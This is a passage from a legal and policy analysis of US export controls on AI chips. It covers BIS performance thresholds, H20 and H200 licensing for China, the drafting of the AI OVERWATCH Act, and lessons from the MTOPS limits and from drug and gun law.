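| MI325X | 6,500 GB/s memory (2026) | about 6,000 | about 8% |

Companies designed the chips in the first four rows to fit a limit, but BIS apparently chose a limit that the MI325X would already meet. The next most powerful chip on the market was Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200, with a TPP of around 40,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so either the TPP limit or the memory limit alone would have excluded it. The memory limit matters for a chip that nobody was yet selling, a scaled-up version of the H20's design with modest processing power and very fast memory.

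The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the policy in terms of US leadership in AI, but gave no calculation linking the limits of 21,000 and 6,500 to what a Chinese laboratory or army could do with the chips. This approach has the advantage that everyone knows which products BIS meant, and an exporter whose own arithmetic puts the MI325X at 21,010 can point out that BIS named it as an example. The drawback is that Nvidia could raise the H200's TPP by 32 per cent and its memory speed by 35 per cent and stay under both limits.

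A chip built only for China would have trouble meeting the limit on quantity. An applicant has to show that the total TPP of a product exported to China or Macau will be no more than half the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so a new H20 with no American buyers would not qualify. Its maker could sell the chip in the United States first, but would need real American demand for a product designed to be weaker than the best available. BIS's summary also described the policy as covering chips "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication", which would exclude every later design, but the text BIS added to the regulations does not include that condition.

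The quantity condition also has drafting problems. BIS counts US shipments from the product's launch up to the application, so the allowance grows as a chip ages. The text is unclear about whether an applicant must count only its own exports or everyone's, and a reseller cannot know everyone's total.

### The entry after November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, but neither Holland & Knight nor Morrison Foerster lists a new performance threshold among the changes. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), published after the rule took effect, still describes 3A090.a in terms of TPP and performance density. The 4,800 threshold is more than four years old, and the chip it was modelled on dates from 2020.

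The November changes affect who can rely on a chip being below the limits. BIS has removed some of the ways factories and packaging companies can rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country where AI chips need a licence. Factories also need a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised", two statuses that BIS gives to designers it trusts. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot be "authorised" and will be affected immediately unless they already have approval. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed one of the deadlines attached to these statuses by about eight months, to 31 December 2026.

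The November rule sets a remote-access limit of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, and dividing the limit by the TPP of one chip gives 758. Running at peak speed, that many chips would take about 154 days to do a training run of 10^25 operations.

### What the permitted chips were worth

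Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped sales, and said the requirement kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion. Since the H20 is slow at arithmetic, Chinese companies probably wanted it mainly to run trained models.

The H200 is a much larger concession than the H20, with 6.7 times the TPP and about 20 per cent more memory bandwidth. If all of the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 were H200s, they would supply as much arithmetic as 5.9 million H20s, or more than 1,100 data centres at November's remote-access limit. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At about 12,000 TPP per Huawei chip, a commonly cited figure for the 910C, the approved H200s would have nearly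 six times the total TPP of that output, though Huawei has probably increased production since.

These are estimates of what China was allowed to buy, and it received far less. Few H200s had arrived by the end of the summer, and the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed version. Nvidia still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The published limits were also not the only influence on the approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed them up.

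Nvidia has argued throughout that tight limits help its Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. A member of Congress commenting on the 2022 rule passed on a constituent's similar warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and meant to keep its controls focused.

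Whether Nvidia is right depends mostly on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or factory capacity. If they lack customers, every H200 sold in China takes an order from Huawei and slows its progress. If they lack factory capacity, Huawei sells everything it can make anyway, and each H200 adds to China's total computing power. Kessler's figure suggests that capacity was the limit, at least in 2025. Nvidia's argument is stronger on software, since engineers who write for Nvidia chips tend to keep buying them, but that benefit takes years to build up, while China gets the computing power as soon as the chips arrive.

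Opinion in Washington has turned against Nvidia. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying that removed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for AI chips, from the annual defence bill. BIS then put a version of that idea into the January rule, which requires applicants to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach a tougher bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the next defence package.

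### Where else a line could go

With nothing on sale between the MI325X and the B200, BIS could have set the TPP limit anywhere from 21,000 to 40,000 and treated every existing chip the same way. It chose the bottom of that range, which leaves the least room for new designs but makes the MI325X's status depend on how its TPP is rounded. A limit of 30,000 would have removed that doubt, but it would also have allowed a future chip 43 per cent faster than the MI325X. A gap reflects only the products on sale at the time, so a limit set within one can also catch harmless products released later, as the 4,800 limit caught the RTX 4090, a gaming card released days after the rule.

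A drafter could set the line at a level of capability, starting from a harm, such as training a model that helps design weapons, and working back to the computing power it needs. This gives a reason for the number, and it suits a limit on a whole data centre better than a limit on one chip, because a buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Seven H20s have slightly more arithmetic capacity than one H200. A capability limit lets through more than intended as engineers learn to train equally good models with less computing. It also catches large users with no military purpose. For this reason, BIS in November exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products and videos, from the data-centre limit.

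A threshold could be set a fixed distance behind the best chips. The January policy had this effect at first, because the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell. But BIS set the limit at a fixed 21,000 TPP, and now that Nvidia is selling Vera Rubin chips, that limit keeps Chinese buyers two generations back. A drafter who wanted a constant gap would have to write the gap into the rule, perhaps as "no more than half the TPP of the fastest chip on general sale in the United States", and then define "general sale". Under that formula, if Nvidia released a much faster chip, the rule would immediately allow faster chips to be sold to China, whatever the military consequences. If Chinese makers caught up, American companies would still be barred from selling chips that their customers could buy locally.

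The limit could be a moving percentile of the American market, such as the median AI chip sold in the previous year. The result depends on whether the drafter counts chips or computing power. Suppose US customers bought 600,000 chips with a TPP of 15,832 and 400,000 with a TPP of 40,000. The median chip has a TPP of 15,832, but the second group supplies 63 per cent of the computing power, so a median weighted by TPP is 40,000. The lower limit would keep Blackwell chips out of China, while the higher one would let them in. Companies could also shift the figure by selling more small chips, and the government would need sales data that makers treat as confidential.

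Whichever method a drafter picks, someone has to revise the limit later. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, nearly doubled one limit for ordinary processors, from 6,500 to 12,000 million theoretical operations a second, after a presidential announcement. The alternative is to publish the increases in advance, as BIS has done with the transistor limit for chip factories. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes that schedule. Exporters can look up the limit for any future date, but the drafter has to guess years ahead how fast ordinary chips will improve. If the guess is too low, the rule will cover more and more harmless products, and if it is too high, BIS will loosen the control on a timetable its opponents can plan around.

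## Putting the number in the statute or in the regulations

BIS set the chip limits of October 2022, October 2023 and January 2026 by regulation, without a vote in Congress. This let it restrict the A800 less than a year after Nvidia announced the chip. It also let BIS open the way for H200 sales to China about five weeks after President Trump announced them, and members of Congress who objected could stop the change only by passing a new law. Several of them now want the numbers in a statute, which would be harder for a later administration to change.

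### Three places for a number

ECRA leaves the chip limits to BIS, so a prosecutor charges the defendant under the statute and then uses the regulations in force on the day of the shipment to prove that the chip needed a licence. This lets BIS keep up with chipmakers. It also lets BIS relax a limit overnight, and sellers have to follow a long set of regulations that changes several times a year.

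Congress can instead write the limits into the statute, which makes them easy to find and hard to change. This helps only as long as the limits are right, because correcting one requires a new Act unless the original lets officials adjust it.

A statute can also name an entry on BIS's control list. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, covers chips and computers classified under 3A090, 4A090 and a few related numbers, along with any successor numbers. Under this approach, BIS decides which goods are subject to the requirements Congress sets.

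If a statute cites a control number such as 3A090, it may be unclear which version of that entry applies. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a statute citing another law by section number normally adopts that law as it stood when the citing statute was passed, while a reference to a whole body of law normally includes later changes. A control number is more like a section number, so a defendant could argue that "3A090" means the entry as it read on the day of enactment. Drafters can avoid the argument by adding a date, or words such as "as amended from time to time".

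### What the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

The AI OVERWATCH Act uses control numbers and adds limits of its own. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. It would add a section to ECRA, so ECRA's existing penalties would apply. A data-centre chip is a "covered integrated circuit" if it falls under 3A090, 4A090 or a related control number, or is substantially similar to something that does, or reaches any one of these limits:

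- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or a sum of 1,700 for the two

The TPP and density limits cover the same chips as the two tiers of 3A090 combined. The bandwidth limits are new to the published rules and cover the H20, which the TPP and density limits miss. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Intel had given Chinese customers the same three bandwidth figures as the thresholds for needing a licence, so the drafters probably took the figures from the government's private letters to chipmakers.

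The bandwidth clause is broad because it has no minimum TPP. AMD announced its Venice server processors with about 1,600 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. They are ordinary central processors, but the December 2025 wording would count them as AI chips. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced on 30 April, excludes central processors. It does not exclude the chips inside network switches, which can move several thousand gigabytes a second and do almost no arithmetic. Whether the bill covers them would depend on whether they contain a "digital processing unit", a term it borrows from 3A090 without defining.

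Neither bill defines memory or interconnect bandwidth. Both give TPP and performance density the meaning they had in 3A090 on a fixed date, which is 15 December 2025 in the House text and 1 January 2026 in the Senate text. BIS published its bandwidth definitions later in January 2026. Suppose a chip has 1,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and links that carry 500 in each direction. BIS counts both directions, so the total is 2,000, which is over the limit of 1,700. A defendant who counted only one direction would get 1,500, which is under the limit.

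If the statute fixes the formulas as of a certain date, one chip could also have two TPPs. For example, BIS might tell exporters which clock speed to use in the calculation, and this might lower a chip's TPP from 21,300 to 20,700. The regulations would then use 20,700, while the statute would still use 21,300.

The drafters froze the formulas but put no date in the clause on control numbers, so a court would probably read "3A090" to mean the entry as amended over time, despite *Jam*. BIS could then extend the Act immediately by adding chips to 3A090. It could not narrow the Act by raising the limits in 3A090, because the Act's own numbers would still apply.

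The licence clause directs the head of BIS, who "shall require a license" for sales of covered chips to companies in China and other countries of concern, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. It does not directly forbid anyone to ship without one. If BIS were slow to issue a matching regulation, a seller who exported H20s the week after enactment could argue that no rule yet applied to exporters. Prosecutors would reply that the requirement begins "on the date of the enactment". A drafter could settle the point by adding that no person may export a covered chip without a licence.

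### The restricted class

The U.S. Senate text creates a second, narrower group of "restricted" chips. A covered chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The 21,000 figure comes from BIS's January policy. The density limit falls between the density of Nvidia's H200, at 19.4, and those of its newer Blackwell chips. The Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 40,000 on roughly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, a density of about 25. If Nvidia cut that design in half, the TPP would fall to about 20,000, below the TPP limit, but the chip would still be restricted because its density would still be about 25.

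A weaker chip is also restricted if its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026 and it reaches one of the TPP and density limits for covered chips. The table applies both definitions to the chips from earlier sections and to two hypothetical ones.

| Chip | Covered? | Restricted under the 2026 texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Yes, by TPP | No |
| AMD MI325X | Yes, by TPP | No if its density is about 9, yes if it is about 23 |
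| Nvidia H20 | Yes, by bandwidth only | No |
| Nvidia B200 | Yes, by TPP | Yes, by TPP |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | No, because Nvidia sells it for gaming | No |
| Invented chip with a TPP of 5,000, first sold in March 2026 | Yes, by TPP | Yes, by date |
| Invented chip with the H20's figures, first sold in March 2026 | Yes, by bandwidth only | No |

Under BIS's advice on counting base dies, the MI325X would have the lower density. But that advice is in a set of published answers, not in the entry whose meaning the bill would freeze.

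The date clause makes the invented chip with a TPP of 5,000 harder to sell to China than an H200 with three times the TPP. That makes little sense as a measure of military risk, but it would stop the pattern of 2022 and 2023, because a maker could no longer design a new chip to fit just under 21,000. But the restricted class has no bandwidth limit, so Nvidia could design a successor to the H20 with much faster memory and still apply for a licence. The text also does not specify whether an old chip with a new name, or with one feature switched off, counts as "first marketed" on the earlier or the later date.

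In June, Mast offered nearly the same wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would require BIS to refuse every licence for a restricted chip to a country of concern, and the requirement would have no end date.

### Licences, and who may change the numbers

For covered chips outside the restricted class, BIS could still grant licences to Chinese buyers, on strict conditions. Both bills would cancel every existing licence for such buyers, including the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. BIS must then refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a national strategy on the subject. After that, it must notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a licence and certify, among other things, that the sale will not harm the US lead over the buyer's country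 in total installed computing power. Read literally, this condition rules out any sale, since every chip that reaches China narrows the lead a little.

The U.S. House text lets Congress block a licence by joint resolution during the 30-day period. The President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to block a sale the President supports.

Under the House text, BIS may not adjust the Act's limits until 18 months after the strategy reaches Congress, or 24 months under the Senate text. BIS then needs a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, so Commerce could not act alone. The Senate text adds that the change must not harm national security, and that the Commerce Secretary must consult the committees and update the strategy at least 30 days beforehand.

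Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy. If it arrived on 31 March 2027, BIS could grant licences again from mid-April, but could not change any of the limits before the end of September 2028 under the House text or the end of March 2029 under the Senate text. An administration that never sent the strategy would keep the ban on all covered chips in place and never gain the power to change the limits.

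The power to "add or modify technical parameters" would let BIS raise the threshold from 4,800 to 10,000, or add a limit on some new feature. It probably does not let BIS replace the TPP formula, which is in a separate definition with its own date.

Other details can go out of date as quickly as numbers. The December text listed Venezuela as a country of concern "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". American forces captured Maduro sixteen days later, and the Senate text leaves Venezuela out. Both bills exempt approved American companies that run their own data centres abroad from licences under sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the regulations. Section 744.24, on remote access, came later, so on this wording an exempt company could still need a licence under it.

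### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The Act's supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* records that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but that version had no comparable chip provisions.

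Senator Jim Banks' office announced on 14 July that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate defence bill (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On the same day the Senate voted against starting debate on the bill, for reasons unrelated to chips. The bill was still stalled when the Nvidia scandal of November revived interest in export controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed, Eastland reports, and the final text was due for release within days. Her sources on the deal said the bills had changed very little.

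Accounts of the ban on the most advanced chips differ. Banks's office described an 18-month extension of the President's policy, and a news item that it reposted, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), reported that negotiators had cut the ban from two years. Eastland writes of "at least 18 months", while Lau and colleagues describe the updated Act as a permanent ban that also covers remote access. In the earlier texts, the ban on restricted chips had no end date, but BIS could change the definition of a restricted chip after 24 months. These accounts could all be partly right if the final version keeps that structure with a wait of 18 months, because the ban would then be permanent but BIS could later change which chips it covers. A lawyer should check this first when the text comes out, since a ban that expires after 18 months would have a very different effect.

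### The 2,000 MTOPS limit

Congress has written a computing limit into a defence act before. In 1997, after American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, it set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS in the defence act for fiscal year 1998. MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. The limit applied to exports to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could previously buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS, and needed a licence if any of five agencies objected within ten days.

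The President could raise the limit, but the new number took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. In 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

| President's announcement | New limit (MTOPS) | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
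| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The limit rose 95-fold in about four years, much faster than processors improved, because manufacturers were putting more processors into ordinary business servers and buyers could link small machines into large ones. The waiting period made each new limit out of date by the time it took effect. The Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that Apple launched at the end of August 1999, exceeded the limit of 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton had already announced the increase to 6,500, but the old limit stayed in force until January. The limit of 28,000, by contrast, lasted only about three weeks because the wait for its successor was shorter.

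If Congress had barred any change for 18 months from July 1999, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would do from the date of the strategy, the limit would have stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2001. By then the President thought 85,000 was right. The comparison is imperfect because the Act leaves out gaming cards and, in its 2026 versions, ordinary processors, the goods that kept crossing the MTOPS line. Cheap data-centre chips would still cross the Act's threshold. A TPP of 4,800 was close to the best on the market in 2022 and is about an eighth of a B200's.

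Raising the number eventually stopped working. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that MTOPS was no longer a valid basis for export controls, partly because machines could be linked together. The government kept the measure until April 2006, when BIS replaced it because it no longer separated ordinary machines from specialised ones. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed of a vector processor, the type found in specialised supercomputers, by 0.9 and that of any other processor by 0.3. BIS set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector machine reached the limit at a peak speed of 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a server with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

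Raising the MTOPS limit could not have separated the two machines, because the old formula gave them similar scores. TPP could have the same problem if ordinary server processors became as fast at AI arithmetic as today's accelerators. BIS could then write a new formula into 3A090, but under the 2025 and 2026 texts the statute would still use TPP.

### Can an agency define a crime?

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, and defendants have long argued that an agency therefore cannot decide what counts as a crime. The leading case is *Touby v. United States* (1991), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby for making Euphoria, a drug the Drug Enforcement Administration had banned by temporary order. Congress may let an agency fill in a criminal law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Toubys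 argued that criminal cases need a stricter test, but the Court did not decide this because the drug statute would pass a stricter test too. The statute required the agency to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider three listed factors, and give 30 days' notice. The order lapsed after a year unless the agency extended it for a few months, and defendants could challenge it at trial.

ECRA has fewer safeguards. BIS need not give notice, its limits do not expire, and Congress has exempted its decisions from the usual court review. A challenge to this delegation would probably still fail. Courts let Congress delegate more freely on national security and foreign trade, and in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992) a federal appeals court upheld an earlier export statute that also ruled out ordinary court review. The AI OVERWATCH Act would be safer from such a challenge, because Congress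 would set the starting numbers and the conditions for changing them. A statute that refers to a control number BIS can revise should also survive. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to apply state criminal laws on federal land, including laws the states passed later.

Due process also requires fair notice, meaning that an ordinary person can tell from the law what it forbids. A TPP limit is clear to anyone who can read a datasheet. The bill's phrase "related Export Control Classification Numbers" is much less clear, and a drafter could easily list the numbers instead. Publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, normally counts as notice to everyone, whether or not they read it, but a private letter to Nvidia does not.

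The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish conduct that was legal when it took place. Cancelling old licences does not break this rule if BIS applies the cancellation only to later shipments. The clause on chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 does not break it either, because the offence would be an export after enactment. The rule does not protect someone who smuggled a chip in 2025 if BIS raises the limit in 2027 and the chip is no longer on the list. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the government had withdrawn a price regulation before prosecutors charged the defendants with breaking it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the statute behind the regulation was still in force.

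### The year when BIS was not enforcing its own rule

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that companies can lack clear notice of what the law requires even when the number is clear. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS promised not to enforce the rule. Its worldwide licence requirement was new, but the rule had also moved the headquarters requirement of November 2023, which covers buyers with a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, to a different place in the regulations. BIS did not state clearly until its guidance of 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that the headquarters requirement had applied throughout.

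Suppose a dealer in Texas sold H200 servers without a licence in October 2025 to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. The government has a good case that the sale was illegal. A press announcement cannot amend a regulation, and the regulations still required a licence on any reading. BIS had promised only not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the licence requirement based on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered was older than that rule.

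The dealer could reply that the requirement then existed only in wording the Diffusion Rule had added, and that BIS had published no list of the parts it was still enforcing. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with discharging waste without a permit could try to show that the government's regulations had misled it. The dealer's position is weaker, because those regulations had suggested that no permit was necessary, whereas BIS had only promised not to enforce. BIS had also published warnings about chips reaching China on the day of the announcement.

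The dealer would therefore have trouble avoiding an administrative penalty. Wilfulness would be much harder to prove, because export lawyers could reasonably have disagreed at the time about whether the sale was lawful. An email suggesting that staff leave the parent company off the form would make it easier to prove. If the sale took place in July 2026, after the guidance, the dealer could hardly claim to have been misled.

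The AI OVERWATCH Act would put the headquarters requirement into the statute, so no later rule could accidentally change it. Officials could still decline to enforce it, and sellers would need to know how that affected them. When an agency suspends part of a rule, it can prevent disputes over what remains in force by publishing a same-day Federal Register notice listing, paragraph by paragraph, what still applies.

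## Covering near-copies and counting quantities: lessons from drug, gun and cigarette law

Nvidia answered each numerical limit on its chips with a product just under it, and its customers' suppliers can do the same with lesser-known limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told chip factories to be suspicious of any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Fifteen months later BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors, then have another company package it into a product over the limits.

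Gun makers did something similar after Congress banned new "assault weapons" for ten years in 1994. The ban covered certain rifles by name, and any semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine and at least two of five listed features, such as a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed those two features and went on selling much the same rifles. Congress had also banned "copies or duplicates" of the named rifles, but with the more precise features test available, officials applied those words mainly to exact copies.

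### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

Chemists who make illegal drugs can change a molecule slightly so that it is no longer on the government's list. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the Act, an unlisted drug can be an "analogue" if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, the two most tightly controlled groups. Another part of the definition concerns whether the drug's effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or stronger, or whether the seller claims or intends such an effect. Courts treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it.

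The leading case, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), concerned "bath salts", stimulant powders that Stephen McFadden sold to a video store in Virginia for $15 a gram. He compared them to cocaine, but some of his labels read "not for human consumption". The trial judge told the jury to decide whether he had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like a controlled drug's, and had intended people to take it. The Supreme Court held that he also had to know he was dealing with a controlled substance. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, prosecutors can prove this by showing either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

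Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with part of this. He pointed out that two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, are both used as recreational drugs, but only hydrocodone is controlled. Someone can know exactly what he is selling and still not know its legal status, as is often the case for dealers in computer hardware.

McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted his reading. The Court replied that the text was clear and that requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness anyway. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), however, a federal judge in Colorado had found the Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET, partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration's own chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to a listed drug's. The agency put AET on the list the next year. Eight days after *McFadden*,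 in *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for vagueness and rejected the idea that a law cannot be too vague if it clearly covers some cases. But the Court said it was not casting doubt on laws that apply a loose standard to a defendant's actual conduct, as the analogue statute does.

Congress has since used a more exact method for fentanyl-related drugs. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 covers substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change described in the Act. A chemist can check a molecule against those changes without judging how similar it is to fentanyl overall.

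### Chips that resemble listed chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the older method. Both the U.S. House and Senate texts cover a product that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one classified under 3A090, 4A090 or a related number. This includes "certain similar products" under 5A002.z, the paragraph for encryption equipment that meets the chip limits. Neither text specifies which features matter or how close they have to be.

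A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300, a density of 2.5, memory bandwidth of 1,300 gigabytes a second and interconnect bandwidth of 350 would fall just below every numerical limit in the bill. Its TPP would be 4 per cent below that of a chip at 2,400, in the lower tier of 3A090, and an engineer would call the two substantially similar. If the bill covers the chip at 2,300, a seller can't tell whether it also covers one at 2,100 or 1,800, and the limit of 2,400 is of little use to him. If the bill doesn't cover it, the "substantially similar" clause adds little beyond the encryption equipment.

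A court would probably choose the narrow reading, because Congress would have had no reason to write such exact limits if a vague clause covered everything slightly below them. Judges in criminal cases also resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

Proof that a seller knew a product's features would be enough against a drug dealer but not against a chip seller, because ECRA makes only wilful violations a crime. The clause could therefore help to convict a seller who wrote to a colleague that a chip was an H100 in all but name and needed a licence, but not one who shipped a chip after checking that it fell below every limit.

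Administrative penalties have no such safeguard. The honest seller of the invented chip could avoid prison and still have to pay a large fine. Courts accept more vagueness in civil rules for businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that mistakes have less severe consequences than under a criminal law, and that a company can consult the rules, or ask officials what they mean, before it acts. An exporter can already ask BIS to classify a chip, but BIS would answer with a control number, and the similarity clause matters only for products that have no such number. The bill would need its own procedure for asking whether the clause covers a chip, with a deadline for the reply.

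A drafter who wants to catch near-copies could follow the fentanyl law and list the changes that turn a covered chip into a near-copy. The clause might cover any chip that a maker produces by reducing a covered chip's active processing units, clock speed, links or memory. This would cover the A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090 D, and the factory's records would show whether two products use the same die. It would also catch many harmless products, since makers routinely switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the chip as a cheaper model. A minimum TPP, such as 1,000, would exclude the weakest of them.

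### Bump stocks, and definitions by mechanism

Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the part of a semi-automatic rifle that rests against the shoulder. It lets the rifle slide back and forth, so the recoil keeps knocking the trigger against the shooter's finger. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with 700 to 950 for the military's M16 and about 60 for an ordinary shooter with a semi-automatic rifle.

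A gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017. The federal firearms agency, the ATF, then declared that rifles fitted with them were machine guns, though it had earlier concluded the opposite on more than ten occasions. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six to three that the agency had exceeded its powers. The majority reasoned that the trigger of a rifle with a bump stock must still reset before each shot, so each shot is a separate "function" of the trigger, however fast the rifle fires. The ATF warned that this reading would make evasion easy. The majority answered that a law can draw a narrower line than its purpose might suggest without being useless, and that Congress could have defined machine guns by rate of fire. Justice Alito wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with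 a bump stock, but that only Congress could change the text.

A court would presumably treat chips the same way, and would not have put the A800 under the 2022 entry merely because it was nearly as useful as the A100. BIS could cover such a chip by rewriting its own entry, but if Congress puts the limits in a statute, BIS, like the ATF, won't be able to extend them by reinterpreting the words.

TPP is more like rate of fire than a trigger mechanism, so it is harder to design around. Some shooters can fire an unmodified rifle as fast as one with a bump stock by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop, so a law based on achievable speed might cover ordinary rifles. TPP avoids this problem because it depends only on the chip. However, both 3A090 and the bill apply their limits to chips with "digital processing units", so a maker whose chip did its multiplications in analogue circuits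 could use the kind of argument that won in *Cargill*.

Gun law also offers a useful model for covering products that are easy to upgrade. The definition of a machine gun includes a weapon that "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically, and parts meant for converting other weapons. A chip rule could cover any chip that has, or can readily be restored to, a TPP of 4,800, along with software made to unlock the extra speed. This would cover a chip that its maker had slowed only by a software setting, but not one with permanently disabled circuits.

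### Chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres

A drafter can also separate products by purpose, as the note to 3A090 does for gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800. A faster gaming card is still controlled, but its seller can use an easier procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, describes two licence exceptions for such cards. One allows sales to China after the seller notifies BIS, and the other covers most other destinations without notice. BIS warned in April 2024 that neither is available for sanctioned countries such as Russia or Iran.

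When BIS receives a notice about a sale to China, officials check whether the chip's TPP is above 2,800 or its memory bandwidth is above 1,000 gigabytes a second, and whether the buyer will put the chips in a cluster or has military ties. The RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300 and bandwidth of about 1,008, exceeds both figures. BIS can therefore question a sale of 5,000 of these cards to one address in Shenzhen before they ship.

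The AI OVERWATCH Act would exclude any chip or product "not designed or marketed" for data centres, whatever its performance.

| Product | Under the regulations (January 2025 text) | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D, TPP about 4,700 | Outside 3A090 | Excluded |
| RTX 4090, TPP about 5,300 | In 3A090, but can go to China after notice to BIS | Excluded |
| Invented gaming card, TPP 16,000 | In 3A090, but can go to China after notice to BIS | Excluded |
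| Invented desktop workstation with an H200 inside | In 4A090, and notice might arguably be enough | Arguably excluded |
| H200 server | In 4A090, licence required | Covered |

The bill would not repeal the regulations, so BIS could still require notice for the RTX 4090. But if a later administration relaxed the rule, the statute would not stop a hypothetical card as fast as an H200 from going to China without any check.

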